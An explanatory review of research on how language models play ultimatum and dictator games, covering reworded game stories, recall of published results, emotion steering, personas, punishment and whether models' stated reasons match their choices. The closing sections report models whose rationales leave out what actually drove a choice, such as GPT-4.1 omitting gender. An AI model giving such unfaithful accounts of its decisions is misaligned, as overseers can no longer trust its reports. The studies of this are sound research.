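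Personas usually had little effect. Cook and colleagues assigned the models 60 fictional characters, with details such as age, occupation and education. Differences between the characters explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% for any other model. Gemma 3 had offered nothing without a persona but gave some money away when it had one.

### The same payoffs as a currency trade

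The unmasked prompt contains the rule "If Player B rejects, player A gets the whole pot." In the currency trade, a trader can offer an institutional buyer a position worth, say, $201,000 at a discount *p*. If the buyer refuses, "the trader will simply close the position at current market rates" and receive the full $201,000. The trader has the same possible payoffs as Player A, and any discount is a gift to the buyer.

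Cook and colleagues also wrote stories about a landlord who can reduce a tenant's rent and a traveler who can sell leftover yen at a discount. In both, a refusal still leaves the landlord or traveler with the full amount. The next table compares these stories with the unmasked adviser's version because the prompts in all four columns ask the model for advice.

| Model | Unmasked game | Rent reduction | Yen sold to an acquaintance | Currency trade |
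|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 22% | 39% | 0–6% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 16% | 53% | 12–29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 23% | 16% | 11–24% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 26% | 13% | 14–43% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | not reported | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | not reported | 0% | 0% |

The currency-trade figures are for a $201,000 position. Four of them are ranges because the regressions use the logarithm of the amount, and the paper doesn't specify whether it is natural or base 10. Each regression uses only 39 answers.

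OLMo 2 is the clearest case of masking. Its answers had Player A give away half, despite the reminder that A wanted points, but had the trader give away almost nothing. Phi 4's offer also fell in the currency trade, though not to zero. The evidence is weaker for Phi 4's two reasoning versions because their ranges are wide.

Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency stories, but they had already advised Player A to offer almost nothing. Scout's drop from 45% as a player to zero in the currency trade may come more from giving advice than from the rewording. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the original game, so the currency stories couldn't lower its offers. The rent story raised its offer to 13%.

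Phi 4's advice about the yen is hard to explain as fairness. A 53% discount means selling $1,000 worth of yen to an acquaintance for $470, when an exchange service would pay the full $1,000. Phi 4 may tend to choose the midpoint. It may also sometimes have written 0.5 to mean half a percent.

### Why a new story might change the answer

One explanation is that the models recognize the original game as a famous experiment and reproduce its results, but don't recognize it when it is reworded to be about currency. Cook and colleagues think such recall at least partly explains why masking works, because the models' written reasoning referred to research on these games and the masks seemed to draw it away from that research. They didn't try to separate recall from preferences.

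Alternatively, the models may follow a fairness norm that doesn't apply to the new story. In the original game, the pot "must be divided" and neither player has a prior claim to it. The trader in the new story already owns the currency, and few people think a seller owes half its value to an institutional buyer. A person can split a windfall equally and sell currency at the market price without being inconsistent.

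Cook and colleagues also designed the masks to increase social distance, meaning how remote or anonymous the other party seems. They cite experiments by Hoffman and colleagues (1996), Bohnet and Frey (1999), and Charness and Gneezy (2008) as evidence that people too show less concern for others when social distance is greater. The available options matter too. Niszczota and Antoniou point to a 2007 experiment by List in which dictators were less generous once they could take money as well as give it.

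Finally, the models may not have recognized that the stories had the same payoffs. The currency prompt first mentions offering "a portion of this position" and then describes selling the entire position at a discount, so a model could easily mix up who gains what. In the rent story, the models may have relied on typical rent reductions instead of working out the payoffs.

These explanations predict different results in further tests.

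| Test | Recall | A norm that no longer applies | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the experiment in the masked prompt | Offers move toward published results | No change | Little change |
| Use an unfamiliar story about a shared windfall | Equal splits become less common | Equal splits remain | Depends on whether the model understands it |
| Ask what each side receives for a given *p* | Correct answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
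| Ask people to rate each possible choice | Offers need not follow the ratings | Offers follow the ratings | Offers need not follow the ratings |

Cook and colleagues made the person buying the yen either a best friend or an acquaintance and kept the rest of the story the same. If the models were responding to social distance, the friend should get a larger discount. The difference was about 2 percentage points or less for all five models in that regression, and was not statistically significant for any of the four that offered a discount. This is evidence against social distance as the explanation, but it is not very strong, because the seller knows the buyer in both versions. The comparison also doesn't test whether ownership matters.

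### How much is recall?

Araujo and Uhlig concluded from the models' rationales that "Parrot Mode", in which a model copies answers from published experiments, plays little to no role. But they warn that a rationale doesn't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer, and a model could reproduce a published result without mentioning it. Some of the rationales used game-theoretic terms, sometimes incorrectly.

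Bin Tareaf tested recall without relying on rationales. He asked his 12 models, outside the game, whether they could name the experiment from its instructions. Their ability to name it didn't predict how they behaved in the game. This is better evidence against simple recall, but 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A model may also be influenced by familiar text that it can't name.

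He also changed the format of the prompts but not their information, for example by putting a persona in a table. Across these versions, the average ultimatum offers of two small Qwen3 models varied by almost half the sum, while those of three older Qwen models didn't change. Each version had only two runs of 50 games, so these results are tentative. Still, no plausible fairness norm depends on a prompt's layout, so a large change in offers after masking isn't enough to show that the model is responding to the new social situation.

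### Forty stories for the same game

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested a much larger set of stories, with 40 versions of each of seven economic tasks. ChatGPT wrote most of them. In the example ultimatum stories, the model shares a research grant or a book advance with a collaborator who helped with the work. The sums range from $50,000 to $200,000, and the prompt states what happens if the collaborator refuses. These stories disguise the game much less than the currency trade does, and the other player still has a plausible claim to the money.

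For each model, Dong and colleagues used some of the stories to fit a line relating offers to the size of the sum. They then used the line to predict offers in a story they had left out, and compared its predictions with those of a line fitted to that story alone. They scored the difference from zero, when the predictions match, to one. The score averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.525 for the dictator game.

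The story affects ultimatum offers, but probably much less than 0.48 suggests. A small change in offers could produce that figure, because Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into 20 bins, and their measure depends on whether a prediction changes bins, not on how far it moves. If a model offers about half of each sum, a bin is roughly $3,750 wide, and shifting every offer by 1.5% of the sum would put about half of the predictions in a different bin. By a more familiar measure, using the line from other stories increased the typical prediction error in the ultimatum game by only about 4%.

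Dong and colleagues argue that a model aligned with its user should ignore details that don't affect payoffs. Their argument assumes that the user cares only about payoffs. A model that followed the norm Krupka and Weber measured, that taking is worse than giving, would also seem inconsistent on this measure.

Asking the models to reason step by step made their choices more consistent across stories in five of the seven tasks, but less consistent in the ultimatum game, where the measure of inconsistency rose from about 0.44 to 0.53. The models used fairness language in 89% of their ultimatum reasoning, and Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make a model more sensitive to each story's cues about fairness. If so, the models may be applying a norm that depends on the circumstances, or just continuing the account of fairness each story suggests. Asking people to rate possible offers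 in the same 40 stories would help distinguish these explanations.

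## Whether chatbots refuse low offers out of fairness or spite

Refusals should be better evidence of a fairness norm than generous offers, but many chatbots accept almost any offer. To get more refusals, researchers have tried inducing moods in models, telling them to be greedy or fair, and giving them the measured traits of real people. Models often refuse more under these conditions, but perhaps only because the prompt asks them to act like someone who would refuse.

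### Sadness and disgust

Harlé and Sanfey found in 2007 that sad people refuse unfair offers more often than people in a happy or neutral mood, and Moretti and di Pellegrino found in 2010 that disgust also increases refusals. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models, using versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model played the responder and could answer only "accept" or "reject". The 47 offers covered every positive whole-dollar amount below half of each whole-dollar total from $5 to $15.

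They induced emotions in two ways. One was a prompt that asked the model to pretend to be a person with a certain feeling and gave examples of how such a person talks. The other used no instruction to pretend. It added a steering vector, a direction derived from emotional text, to the model's internal activity.

Sadness and disgust increased refusals in most of the models. The exception was the version of Olmo3 that answers without reasoning first, in which the effect was weaker or reversed. In a gambling task, the same model chose mostly by the order of the options, so it may not have handled the ultimatum game properly either.

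Tak and colleagues report these changes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. It shows the direction of a change but not how often a model refused. If *g* were calculated from individual decisions, it would be about 0.5 whether refusals rose from 10% to 30% or from 40% to 65%.

The choice of offers is a bigger problem, because all 47 were below half. A model that refused more of them may have become more sensitive to unfairness, or it may refuse all offers more often when it acts sad. Including equal splits would have helped separate these explanations. Ten of the offers gave the responder at least 40%, which people almost always accept. An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether the extra refusals were of those offers or of the lowest ones.

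Spite is an unlikely explanation for the effect of sadness on refusals. When Tak and colleagues induced sadness, the models that reason before answering also gave away more as dictators, whereas a spiteful dictator would give nothing. A stronger concern for fairness would explain both changes, but so would imitation of people, who also share more when sad.

### Recalling the research or acting the part

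Tak and colleagues suggest the shifts may be so consistent because the ultimatum game is widely studied and the training data therefore contain many descriptions of how emotions affect play. If that is right, the models may be reproducing a published result.

Other results from the same paper show that models don't always behave like people, even when the human behavior is well known. People usually demand more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it, which is one of the best-known findings in behavioral economics, but all of the models did the reverse. Anger often made the models more generous toward people who needed public assistance, although it makes people less generous. These failures don't rule out recall in the ultimatum game, because a model may have been trained on descriptions of an effect without being able to apply it to a new task.

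A model can also predict, without training on the research, that a disgusted person will turn down an insulting offer. Similar predictions appear in models' written reasoning when they receive emotional prompts in other tasks. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pretend to be angry and choose between $20 and $30, it wrote that its anger would make it stop caring about the choice, and answered that it was indifferent. When they instead applied a steering vector for anger, it chose $30.

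A model that gives up $10 because it was told to sound angry could easily refuse a $1 offer in the ultimatum game for the same reason. Its refusal would then be compliance with an instruction rather than evidence of a norm or of spite. Steering vectors partly avoid this problem because they use no instruction, but a vector derived from sad text may still make the model write what a sad person would write.

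If disguising the game stopped sadness from increasing refusals, chatbots probably learned the original effect from published results. If the effect remained, researchers would still have to determine whether it reflected a fairness norm or a general idea of how sad people behave.

### Greedy, fair and selfless players

Yadav and colleagues told each proposer and responder to be greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings, instead of telling them how to feel. They also varied how the model reasoned. It answered directly, thought step by step, or first described its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Reasoning about what someone believes and wants is called theory of mind. Six models each played ten games for each of the 45 combinations, dividing $10 per game, for a total of 2,700 games.

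Based on earlier research, Yadav and colleagues chose a range of shares they would expect from people with each attitude. A greedy proposer should initially keep at least 70%, a fair one 50% and a selfless one no more than 30%. A greedy responder should accept at least 60%, a fair one 50% and a selfless one no more than 40%. They then measured how far each choice was from the expected range.

The models usually picked a strategy that matched their instructions. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 games, fair proposers chose a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless proposers chose a generous one in 740 of 899. These counts come from an October 2026 version of the paper, which corrected an earlier analysis of how well players followed their assigned beliefs.

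The amounts were less extreme than instructed. Greedy and selfless proposers' opening offers were each about 60 cents further from the expected range than those of fair proposers. Greedy proposers ended up with 60% to 64% of the money on average, roughly what an ordinary human proposer keeps.

No model was closest to the expected ranges in both roles. As proposers, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B made the closest opening offers, and Llama 3.1 8B made the furthest. As responders, Llama 3.1 8B accepted the shares closest to the expected range, and o3-mini accepted those furthest from it.

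Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative limits how greedily or selflessly they play. If so, the greedy proposers would be partly resisting a competing goal, as one would expect from a fairness norm. But the researchers chose the 70% standard themselves, and greedy proposers would have met a standard of 60%. The final split also depends on what the responder will accept. Yadav and colleagues didn't compare the models with versions that lacked the later training, so they can't tell whether that training is responsible.

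Thinking about the other player made little difference to opening offers. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, it brought offers 16 cents closer to the expected range, but answering without any reasoning brought them 14 cents closer. Most of the differences between reasoning methods also became unreliable when Yadav and colleagues allowed for similarities between games from the same setup.

The refusals in this experiment are very weak evidence of fairness or spite, because a game could last five rounds. A greedy responder who refuses $3 in the first round loses nothing if the proposer offers $5 in the second. Two greedy players reached a deal in 94% of their games, so most of their refusals were steps toward an agreement. Yadav and colleagues count refusing an equal split as consistent behavior for a selfless responder, which makes sense only if a later round might let the responder take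 less. Refusals in the fifth round would be more informative, because refusing then leaves both players with nothing.

### Traits and occupations

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave models the traits of 1,000 real Americans, taken from a survey that had measured 21 economic traits such as trust, patience and attitudes to risk. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played as all 1,000 people, with either all 21 traits or the six most representative ones. As responders, the models considered 1,000 offers that people had made in an earlier experiment with 100 coins worth 10 cents each.

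Without a persona, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. When given traits, they refused low offers more often, and their acceptance rates rose gradually with the offer, as people's do. Kitadai and colleagues measured the gap between the models' answers and people's with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must be shifted to match another. The full set of traits reduced the gap by 69% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. For Gemini, six traits reduced it by 64% but the full set by only 24%. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that Gemini may take a long list of traits too literally and refuse too many offers.

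These models may refuse because the persona they are given almost amounts to an instruction to. Its traits include envy, listed as a dislike of having less, and pro-social and anti-social punishment, which usually mean paying to punish selfish people and cooperative people, respectively. A model that is given a high envy score and refuses 10 coins has correctly predicted what an envious person would do. That is useful for simulating people, but it doesn't reveal the model's own preference.

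Researchers could use the same data to learn more about which motives models associate with refusing a low offer. They could raise the score for anti-social punishment while keeping the scores for envy and pro-social punishment fixed, then do the same for each of the other two. If only the envy score affected refusals, for example, the model would be associating refusal with envy. Kitadai and colleagues changed all the traits together, so their results can't separate the effects of each one.

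Even personas with no obvious connection to fairness can change what a responder accepts. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models for the smallest share of $100 they would accept, and ran each condition 100 times. Without a persona, GPT-4o answered $1 every time. They then assigned 14 personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. The minimum differed significantly from the no-persona answers in 29 of the 56 combinations of model and persona, the highest proportion in any of their tasks. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, only 7 of 56 changed.

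Across all the games, occupations had more effect than the other characteristics. A model told to act as a mathematician has no reason to ask for a larger share, unless it associates mathematicians with a different way of bargaining. But Wang and colleagues counted statistically significant changes, which can be very small. If a model has given the same answer 100 times, a move from $1 to $2 may be enough to count as significant.

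They also replaced the open question with a list of 21 options in steps of $5. This significantly changed the answers in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision, which covered five decisions, including the responder's. Some change was unavoidable for GPT-4o as responder because $1 was no longer an option. Researchers should therefore check that a change in refusals is larger than the changes caused by the answer format alone.

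### Paying to punish someone else's unfairness

The motives behind punishment are easier to separate when the punisher isn't the victim. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 1,017 people and four models watch one player divide 30 points with another. Each observer had 10 points and could either accept the division or pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The recipient's earnings stayed the same either way.

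People punished more when the division was more unequal and less when punishment cost more. The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rose sharply from an equal split to one of 16 to 14, then stayed high as the division became more unequal. The models were also less sensitive to the cost, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, which none of the motives discussed here would explain.

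The jump is evidence against spite as the main motive. A spiteful observer who subtracts a quarter of the divider's earnings from the value of their own would pay up to 3.75 points to destroy the 15 points of someone who split equally, and up to 4 points to destroy the 16 points of someone who kept that much. A spiteful observer should therefore punish both dividers about equally often.

A rule that unequal dividers deserve punishment fits the results much better than envy or a desire for equality. The observer is 5 points behind the divider after an equal split and 6 points behind after the slightly unequal one, so envy should increase only a little and doesn't explain the jump. Punishment also makes the two players less equal, since it turns a split of 16 to 14 into 0 to 14.

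However, the prompt may have supplied that rule. The instructions stated that giving exactly 15 points might be fair and that other divisions were not absolutely fair. Each model also received a profile of a human participant, including a score for sensitivity to injustice. People received similar instructions and still responded gradually, so the instructions alone don't explain the difference between people and models. But a model that took the instructions literally would use the same cutoff as these models did.

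Wu and colleagues also found that asking for emotion ratings increased punishment. The effect was stronger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. They interpret this as evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions, but the question may also suggest to a model that the division is upsetting. For people, Wu and colleagues found that a math question in the same format had less effect, so the act of giving a rating is unlikely to explain the increase. For models, the result at least shows that a prompt can increase punishment without telling them to punish.

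### Tests that would isolate spite

Wu and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing spite directly, because it lets the observer hurt someone who divided the money equally. The other experiments mostly measure reactions to unfair offers or to instructions to behave in a certain way, so they leave spite largely untested.

The next table shows the predicted behavior of players with different motives when the sum is $10. The spiteful player again puts a weight of −0.25 on the other player's money, and the envious player has an envy weight of 1/3 and a guilt weight of 0.

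| Situation | Spite | Envy | Punishing unfair proposers | Refusing to accept unfair treatment | Refusing because the prompt suggests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers $1, and a refusal leaves both with nothing | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Random draw gives the responder $1 and the other player $9, and a refusal leaves both with nothing | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
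| Proposer offers $1 and keeps $9 whatever the responder does | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Proposer offers $5, and the responder can then pay $1 to destroy the proposer's $5 | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | Depends on the prompt |

When only the responder loses money from a refusal, a spiteful or envious responder accepts, because refusing means losing $1 without hurting the proposer. A model that still refuses may be following a rule against accepting unfair treatment. It may also just be acting out a role, so researchers would have to run this test without an emotional prompt or a persona.

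Murashige and Ito (2025), in *Reproduction of Human Decision Making by LLM in the Ultimatum Games*, ran a comparison similar to the random draw, with either a program or another agent as the proposer. The responders accepted offers more often when they knew the proposer was a program, as people do.

This could mean the responders were less inclined to punish a program for being unfair. But a responder who refuses out of envy or spite also has less reason to refuse a program's offer, because a program has no use for the money it keeps. The models may also have been reproducing the known human result. A better test would have a random draw decide the split while a person receives the other share.

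The amount a player will pay to hurt a fair proposer can also measure how strong the spite is. If a player gives the proposer's money a weight of −*w*, destroying $5 of it is worth 5*w* dollars to the player. A player who pays $1 but refuses to pay $2 has a *w* between 0.2 and 0.4. A free option to destroy the money would detect even very weak spite, but a model might choose it by mistake or because the prompt draws attention to it. Researchers could check for this by offering the model a free chance to add $5 to the proposer's earnings. A spiteful player would refuse, while a model that tends to take whatever action the prompt offers would accept.

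## Whether the reasons chatbots give match their choices

Chatbots usually explain the splits they propose, often by mentioning fairness. These explanations would be good evidence of a fairness norm if a concern for fairness led to the offer. But a model may also write whatever reason suits an offer it has already made, and then the explanation is only another stated preference.

To test whether a model's reasons match its choices, researchers can give it different motives and see whether its words and choices change together. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 17 open-weight models of 1 to 20 billion parameters.

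### Five personas, from kind to ruthless

The personas were based on the Dark Factor of Personality, or D, a trait that psychologists use to summarize selfish and malicious tendencies. The kindest persona rarely harmed others and put fairness and cooperation ahead of personal gain. The most selfish one pursued its own interests ruthlessly, was willing to harm people, and might enjoy their suffering.

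The players divided €40. Proposers could split it evenly or keep €32 and give the other player €8. Responders were always offered €8. Each model made 1,000 decisions in each role, at each of two randomness settings, for every persona and again with no persona, for a total of over 400,000 decisions. After each decision, the model wrote a rationale of one or two sentences.

| Persona | Proposers who offered half | Responders who accepted €8 |
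|---|---|---|
| 1 (kindest) | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 (most selfish) | 17% | 75% |

(The 78% is worked out from the overall acceptance rate of 80%.)

The rationales changed more steadily. The share using the word "fairness" fell from 89% with the kindest persona to 9% with the most selfish, and the share using "cooperation" fell from 62% to 0.2%. The share using "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Ferraz and colleagues report these trends in both roles.

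Across the five personas, the correlation between proposers' self-interested language and selfish offers was 0.89. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. For responders, the correlation between self-interested language and acceptance was only 0.37, because acceptance rose and then fell as the language became steadily more selfish.

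Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the personas changed what responders wrote but not how they chose. They think the models followed the persona in their language without any matching change in motivation. If correct, this interpretation would strongly support a learned stated preference, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is correct.

### What the correlations leave out

Each correlation is based on five points, one per persona. Each point is precise because it averages about 34,000 decisions, but a correlation across only five points can easily be strong or weak by chance. If we treat the personas as a sample of those the researchers could have written, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.76 to 0.94 for responders and from 0.04 to 0.99 for proposers. These intervals overlap so much that the correlations alone can't show that the roles differ.

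The correlation of 0.37 also provides very little information about the rationales, because numbering the personas from 1 to 5 and correlating those numbers with the acceptance rates gives the same result. Any measure that rose in equal steps from one persona to the next would also give 0.37.

A better test is whether the words in a rationale match the choice made in the same run. Ferraz and colleagues report that common keywords accounted for 86% of the variation in proposers' choices and 54% in responders' choices. Some of this may come from differences between models, since a model that always accepts may also use certain words more often. Still, 54% is a lot for a role in which the words supposedly don't match the choices.

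Responders' refusals also varied with the persona, falling from 31% with the kindest to 8% with the middle one, then rising to 25% with the most selfish. Five of the 17 models accepted every offer whatever their persona, so these rates understate the change in the rest. Refusals among the other twelve must have gone from about 44% to 12% and back up to 35%.

Those twelve models also reacted in different directions, and opposite changes can cancel out in an average. The persona alone explained only 4% of the variation in responders' choices, but the combination of persona and model explained another 26%. Qwen 2.5, for example, accepted much less often as its persona became more selfish.

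The five models that always accepted are the best candidates for a real mismatch between reasons and choices, since their choices never changed. The published word counts pool all the models, so they don't show how much these five models' language changed.

### One choice can have several reasons

A model that always accepts but keeps changing its reason is not necessarily inconsistent. A kind responder could accept €8 because refusing would cost the proposer €32, and a selfish one could accept because €8 is better than nothing. Fewer reasons fit each of a proposer's choices, because one of the two options is clearly the fair one and the other clearly pays more. We should therefore expect proposers' stated reasons to match their choices better, whether or not those reasons describe what produced the choices.

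Refusing can also fit both extremes. The kindest persona cares about fairness, so it has a reason to reject an unfair offer. The most selfish persona may enjoy other people's suffering, and by giving up €8 it can cost the proposer €32. A spiteful player would do this if each €1 the proposer lost were worth more than 25 cents to them. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist the most selfish personas, but the persona's text is a simpler explanation for these refusals.

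Some of the models' vocabulary may also have come from the personas. Only the kindest persona contained the word "fairness", and only the two kindest contained "cooperation". Ferraz and colleagues count "high" as a self-interested word, and its use rose from 4% to 72%, but a model could easily use it to repeat that it had a high D score. A model that copies words from its instructions will produce a steady trend without reasoning about the game.

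The prompt also asked for the decision before the rationale. Language models write text in sequence, so unless a model reasoned before answering, its rationale could not have influenced its decision. Ferraz and colleagues treat the rationales as a sign of how the models processed the personas, but the models could just as well have written them to fit the persona they were given and the decision they had already stated.

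A second version of the experiment supports the idea that the original personas were too vague for responders. Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the personas for five of the models to state what each character thought about unfair offers. The kindest responder was now described as feeling compelled to react to unfair treatment even at a cost, and the most selfish one as considering refusal irrational. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46. Responders could evidently change their choices when the persona specified what to do, although that is closer to obeying an instruction than to having a motive.

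Newer models don't always match their personas either. Ferraz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on a smaller scale. Both models offered half every time with the two kindest personas and never with the other three, and GPT-5.1 accepted every offer. When Yadav and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on four models from 2025 and 2026, selfless proposers still didn't consistently give away as much as their assigned beliefs called for.

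### Whether selfish people refuse more

Ferraz and colleagues compared the models with 4,166 people from a 2025 paper by Hilbig and Thielmann, which used the same two splits of €40. On average, 81% of these people accepted the €8 offer, almost exactly the models' rate.

The comparison across personalities is more confusing because Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about the human result. They write in their introduction that selfish people accept unfair offers more often, but in their literature review and results that selfish people refuse them more often. The second version is correct, since Hilbig and Thielmann counted acceptance as the prosocial choice and found that people with higher D scores made it less often. The odds of acceptance fell by about 60% for each increase of one standard deviation in D, a typical distance from the average score. The mistake matters because Ferraz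 and colleagues predicted that selfish models would accept more, "as observed in humans".

Selfish people might give up €8 because D covers more than wanting money. Its definition also includes harming others out of malice and holding beliefs that justify it. Hilbig and Thielmann also ran a game in which responders could reduce an unfair proposer's money at no cost to themselves, and people with higher D scores did so more often. Either spite or anger at the proposer would explain both results.

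The models' prompt defined D more narrowly, as the extent to which they put their own utility above other people's, and only the most selfish persona mentioned enjoying suffering. A model that took this definition literally would accept the €8. The prompt described a different trait from the one psychologists had measured, so the models' failure to reproduce the human pattern is weak evidence that their language was disconnected from their choices.

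The human data are also limited, because the money was imaginary and the participants were visitors to a website that offers free tests of dark personality. Like a chatbot, they lost no real money by refusing €8.

### Fairness as a way to avoid refusal

Araujo and Uhlig had their six models write the reason before the amounts, so the reason could at least have affected the offer. The models also had no persona to imitate, which removes another problem.

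Refusal was the main risk in the chatbots' rationales. Many recommended giving up some money to make acceptance more likely, and when fairness came up, it was usually as a way to get the offer accepted. Others recommended a generous offer as the safe choice because the responder's needs or minimum acceptable amount were unknown. A proposer who cared only about money could give the same reasons. These reasons would support offering half, but they are a poor justification for giving away most of the money.

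Araujo and Uhlig also note that many models still gave fairness as a reason when they moved away from equal splits in response to the size of the sum or the type of opponent. A learned stated preference would predict this, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because "fair" can describe more than one split, and Araujo and Uhlig describe how common each kind of reason was without giving counts.

Readers can often check whether an offer follows from the reason given without knowing what happened inside the model. One DeepSeek rationale for splitting $10 equally was that this maximizes the total for both players. Every accepted split totals $10, so this is no more a reason to offer $5 than to offer $1. GPT-5 mini's rationale was that a rational responder should accept any positive amount, so offering 1% would earn the most, which does follow if the responder cares only about money.

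Araujo and Uhlig also list mistakes in the models' game theory. Some rationales described the game as "zero-sum", which is wrong because a refusal destroys the money. Others relied on "tit-for-tat", a strategy of copying the opponent's last move, though the game has only one round. The list also includes the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, but this claim can be correct because any division can be a Nash equilibrium.

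### How much money the offers gave up

To test whether models were trying to earn as much as possible, Araujo and Uhlig calculated how much each proposer gave up. Let *U* be the sum and *m* the smallest offer the responder will accept. The most the proposer can earn is *U* − *m*. A proposer who offers *y* earns *U* − *y* if *y* is at least *m*, and nothing otherwise. The forgone share is

(*U* − *m* − actual earnings) ÷ (*U* − *m*).

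They assumed that people accept offers of 25% or more. With $10 at stake, *m* is then $2.50 and a proposer can earn at most $7.50.

| Offer to a person | Proposer earns | Share forgone |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0 | 100% |
| $2.50 | $7.50 | 0% |
| $5 | $5 | 33% |
| $9 | $1 | 87% |

For AI responders, they set *m* to the proposing model's own average minimum for the same sum and pair of players.

By this measure, all six models gave up a lot of money in at least some versions of the game. When playing for themselves against people, Mistral gave up about 65% of what it could have earned and GPT-5 mini about 60%. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models clearly don't maximize their payoff, and that this fits the rationales' emphasis on acceptance.

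But the two models lost money for opposite reasons. Mistral offered people about two-thirds of the sum, far more than it needed to. GPT-5 mini offered them 18% on average, so most of its loss must come from offers below 25%, which are assumed to be refused. A proposer whose main goal was acceptance wouldn't make those offers.

The 96% forgone share for GPT-5 mini advising a person against an AI is even more misleading. Its offers averaged roughly 0.9% of the sum, and the minimum it set for an AI in that position averaged roughly 0.8%. Most of its offers must have fallen slightly below the average minimum, and the formula counts each of those as a total loss, so on a sum of $10, offering a few cents less can change the result from nearly the maximum payoff to nothing.

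The assumed 25% cutoff is also a problem because people don't all share one cutoff. Güth and Kocher put the most profitable offer at around 40% or half, so an equal split may cost a proposer little or nothing against real people, but in this calculation it gives up a third of the possible earnings. Using measured acceptance rates instead of the cutoff would give a much fairer test of whether the models were being prudent.

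### Stated principles and specific choices

Two studies from 2025 compared stated principles with choices outside the ultimatum game. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Gu and colleagues found fairly small gaps on questions about equality and fairness. Questions about reciprocity, or returning good or bad treatment, are closer to what a responder does when refusing an unfair offer. On these questions, how often GPT-4.1 favored its stated principle changed by 0.62 on average between general questions and specific situations, its largest change in any category. The change for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.29. These averages cover only four general questions and 23 situations, so a few odd items could affect them a lot.

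In one of their examples, the reason GPT-4.1 chose changed with its role. The model first agreed that pay should depend on contribution. When it was then told about a colleague who contributed 5% less than others and wanted equal bonuses for everyone, it chose the explanation that he wanted more money. When the prompt made GPT-4.1 the one who contributed less, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. Bicchieri and Chavez found in their bargaining game that people do this too.

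Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. It did take sides in specific situations, so a chatbot can have a revealed preference with no stated preference to compare it with.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, made a larger comparison using 16 values, such as privacy, justice and truthfulness. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value in each possible pair mattered more. Then they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas from the AIRiskDilemmas collection, in which each action supported different values, and ranked the values by how often the models chose actions that supported them.

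The correlation between how the models said they ranked the values and the ranking implied by their choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the rankings were unrelated rather than reversed. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in their choices. Their choices were also more consistent across settings than their stated rankings were across wordings of the question.

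Part of this gap comes from forcing a model to pick one of two values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". When models could give these answers only for the stated values, the two rankings agreed much better, with the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model rising from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them dropped to zero or below, because they rarely took sides and left few choices to rank.

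A question like "Is an equal split fair?" has the same weakness. A model that must answer yes or no may say yes without strongly preferring equal splits, and its later choices will then seem to contradict a principle it held only weakly. Researchers who want to compare stated fairness with offers should let the model answer "it depends" and then ask what it depends on.

The models in all of these studies still lose nothing real by their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, and found that they picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. An ultimatum game could do the same by having two models divide ten tedious tasks, with each having to do all ten if the responder refused. Refusing an unfair division would then mean doing more work, which is closer to a real sacrifice than giving up imaginary dollars.

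### Whether a stated reason identifies what drove the choice

A chatbot's stated reason can fit its choice but leave out what caused it. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 choose a partner for Peter and for Kate, who had the same looks and income. It picked the more attractive candidate for Peter and the one with the higher income for Kate. It explained its choice for Kate in terms of compatibility and didn't mention gender, even though switching from Peter to Kate had changed its answer.

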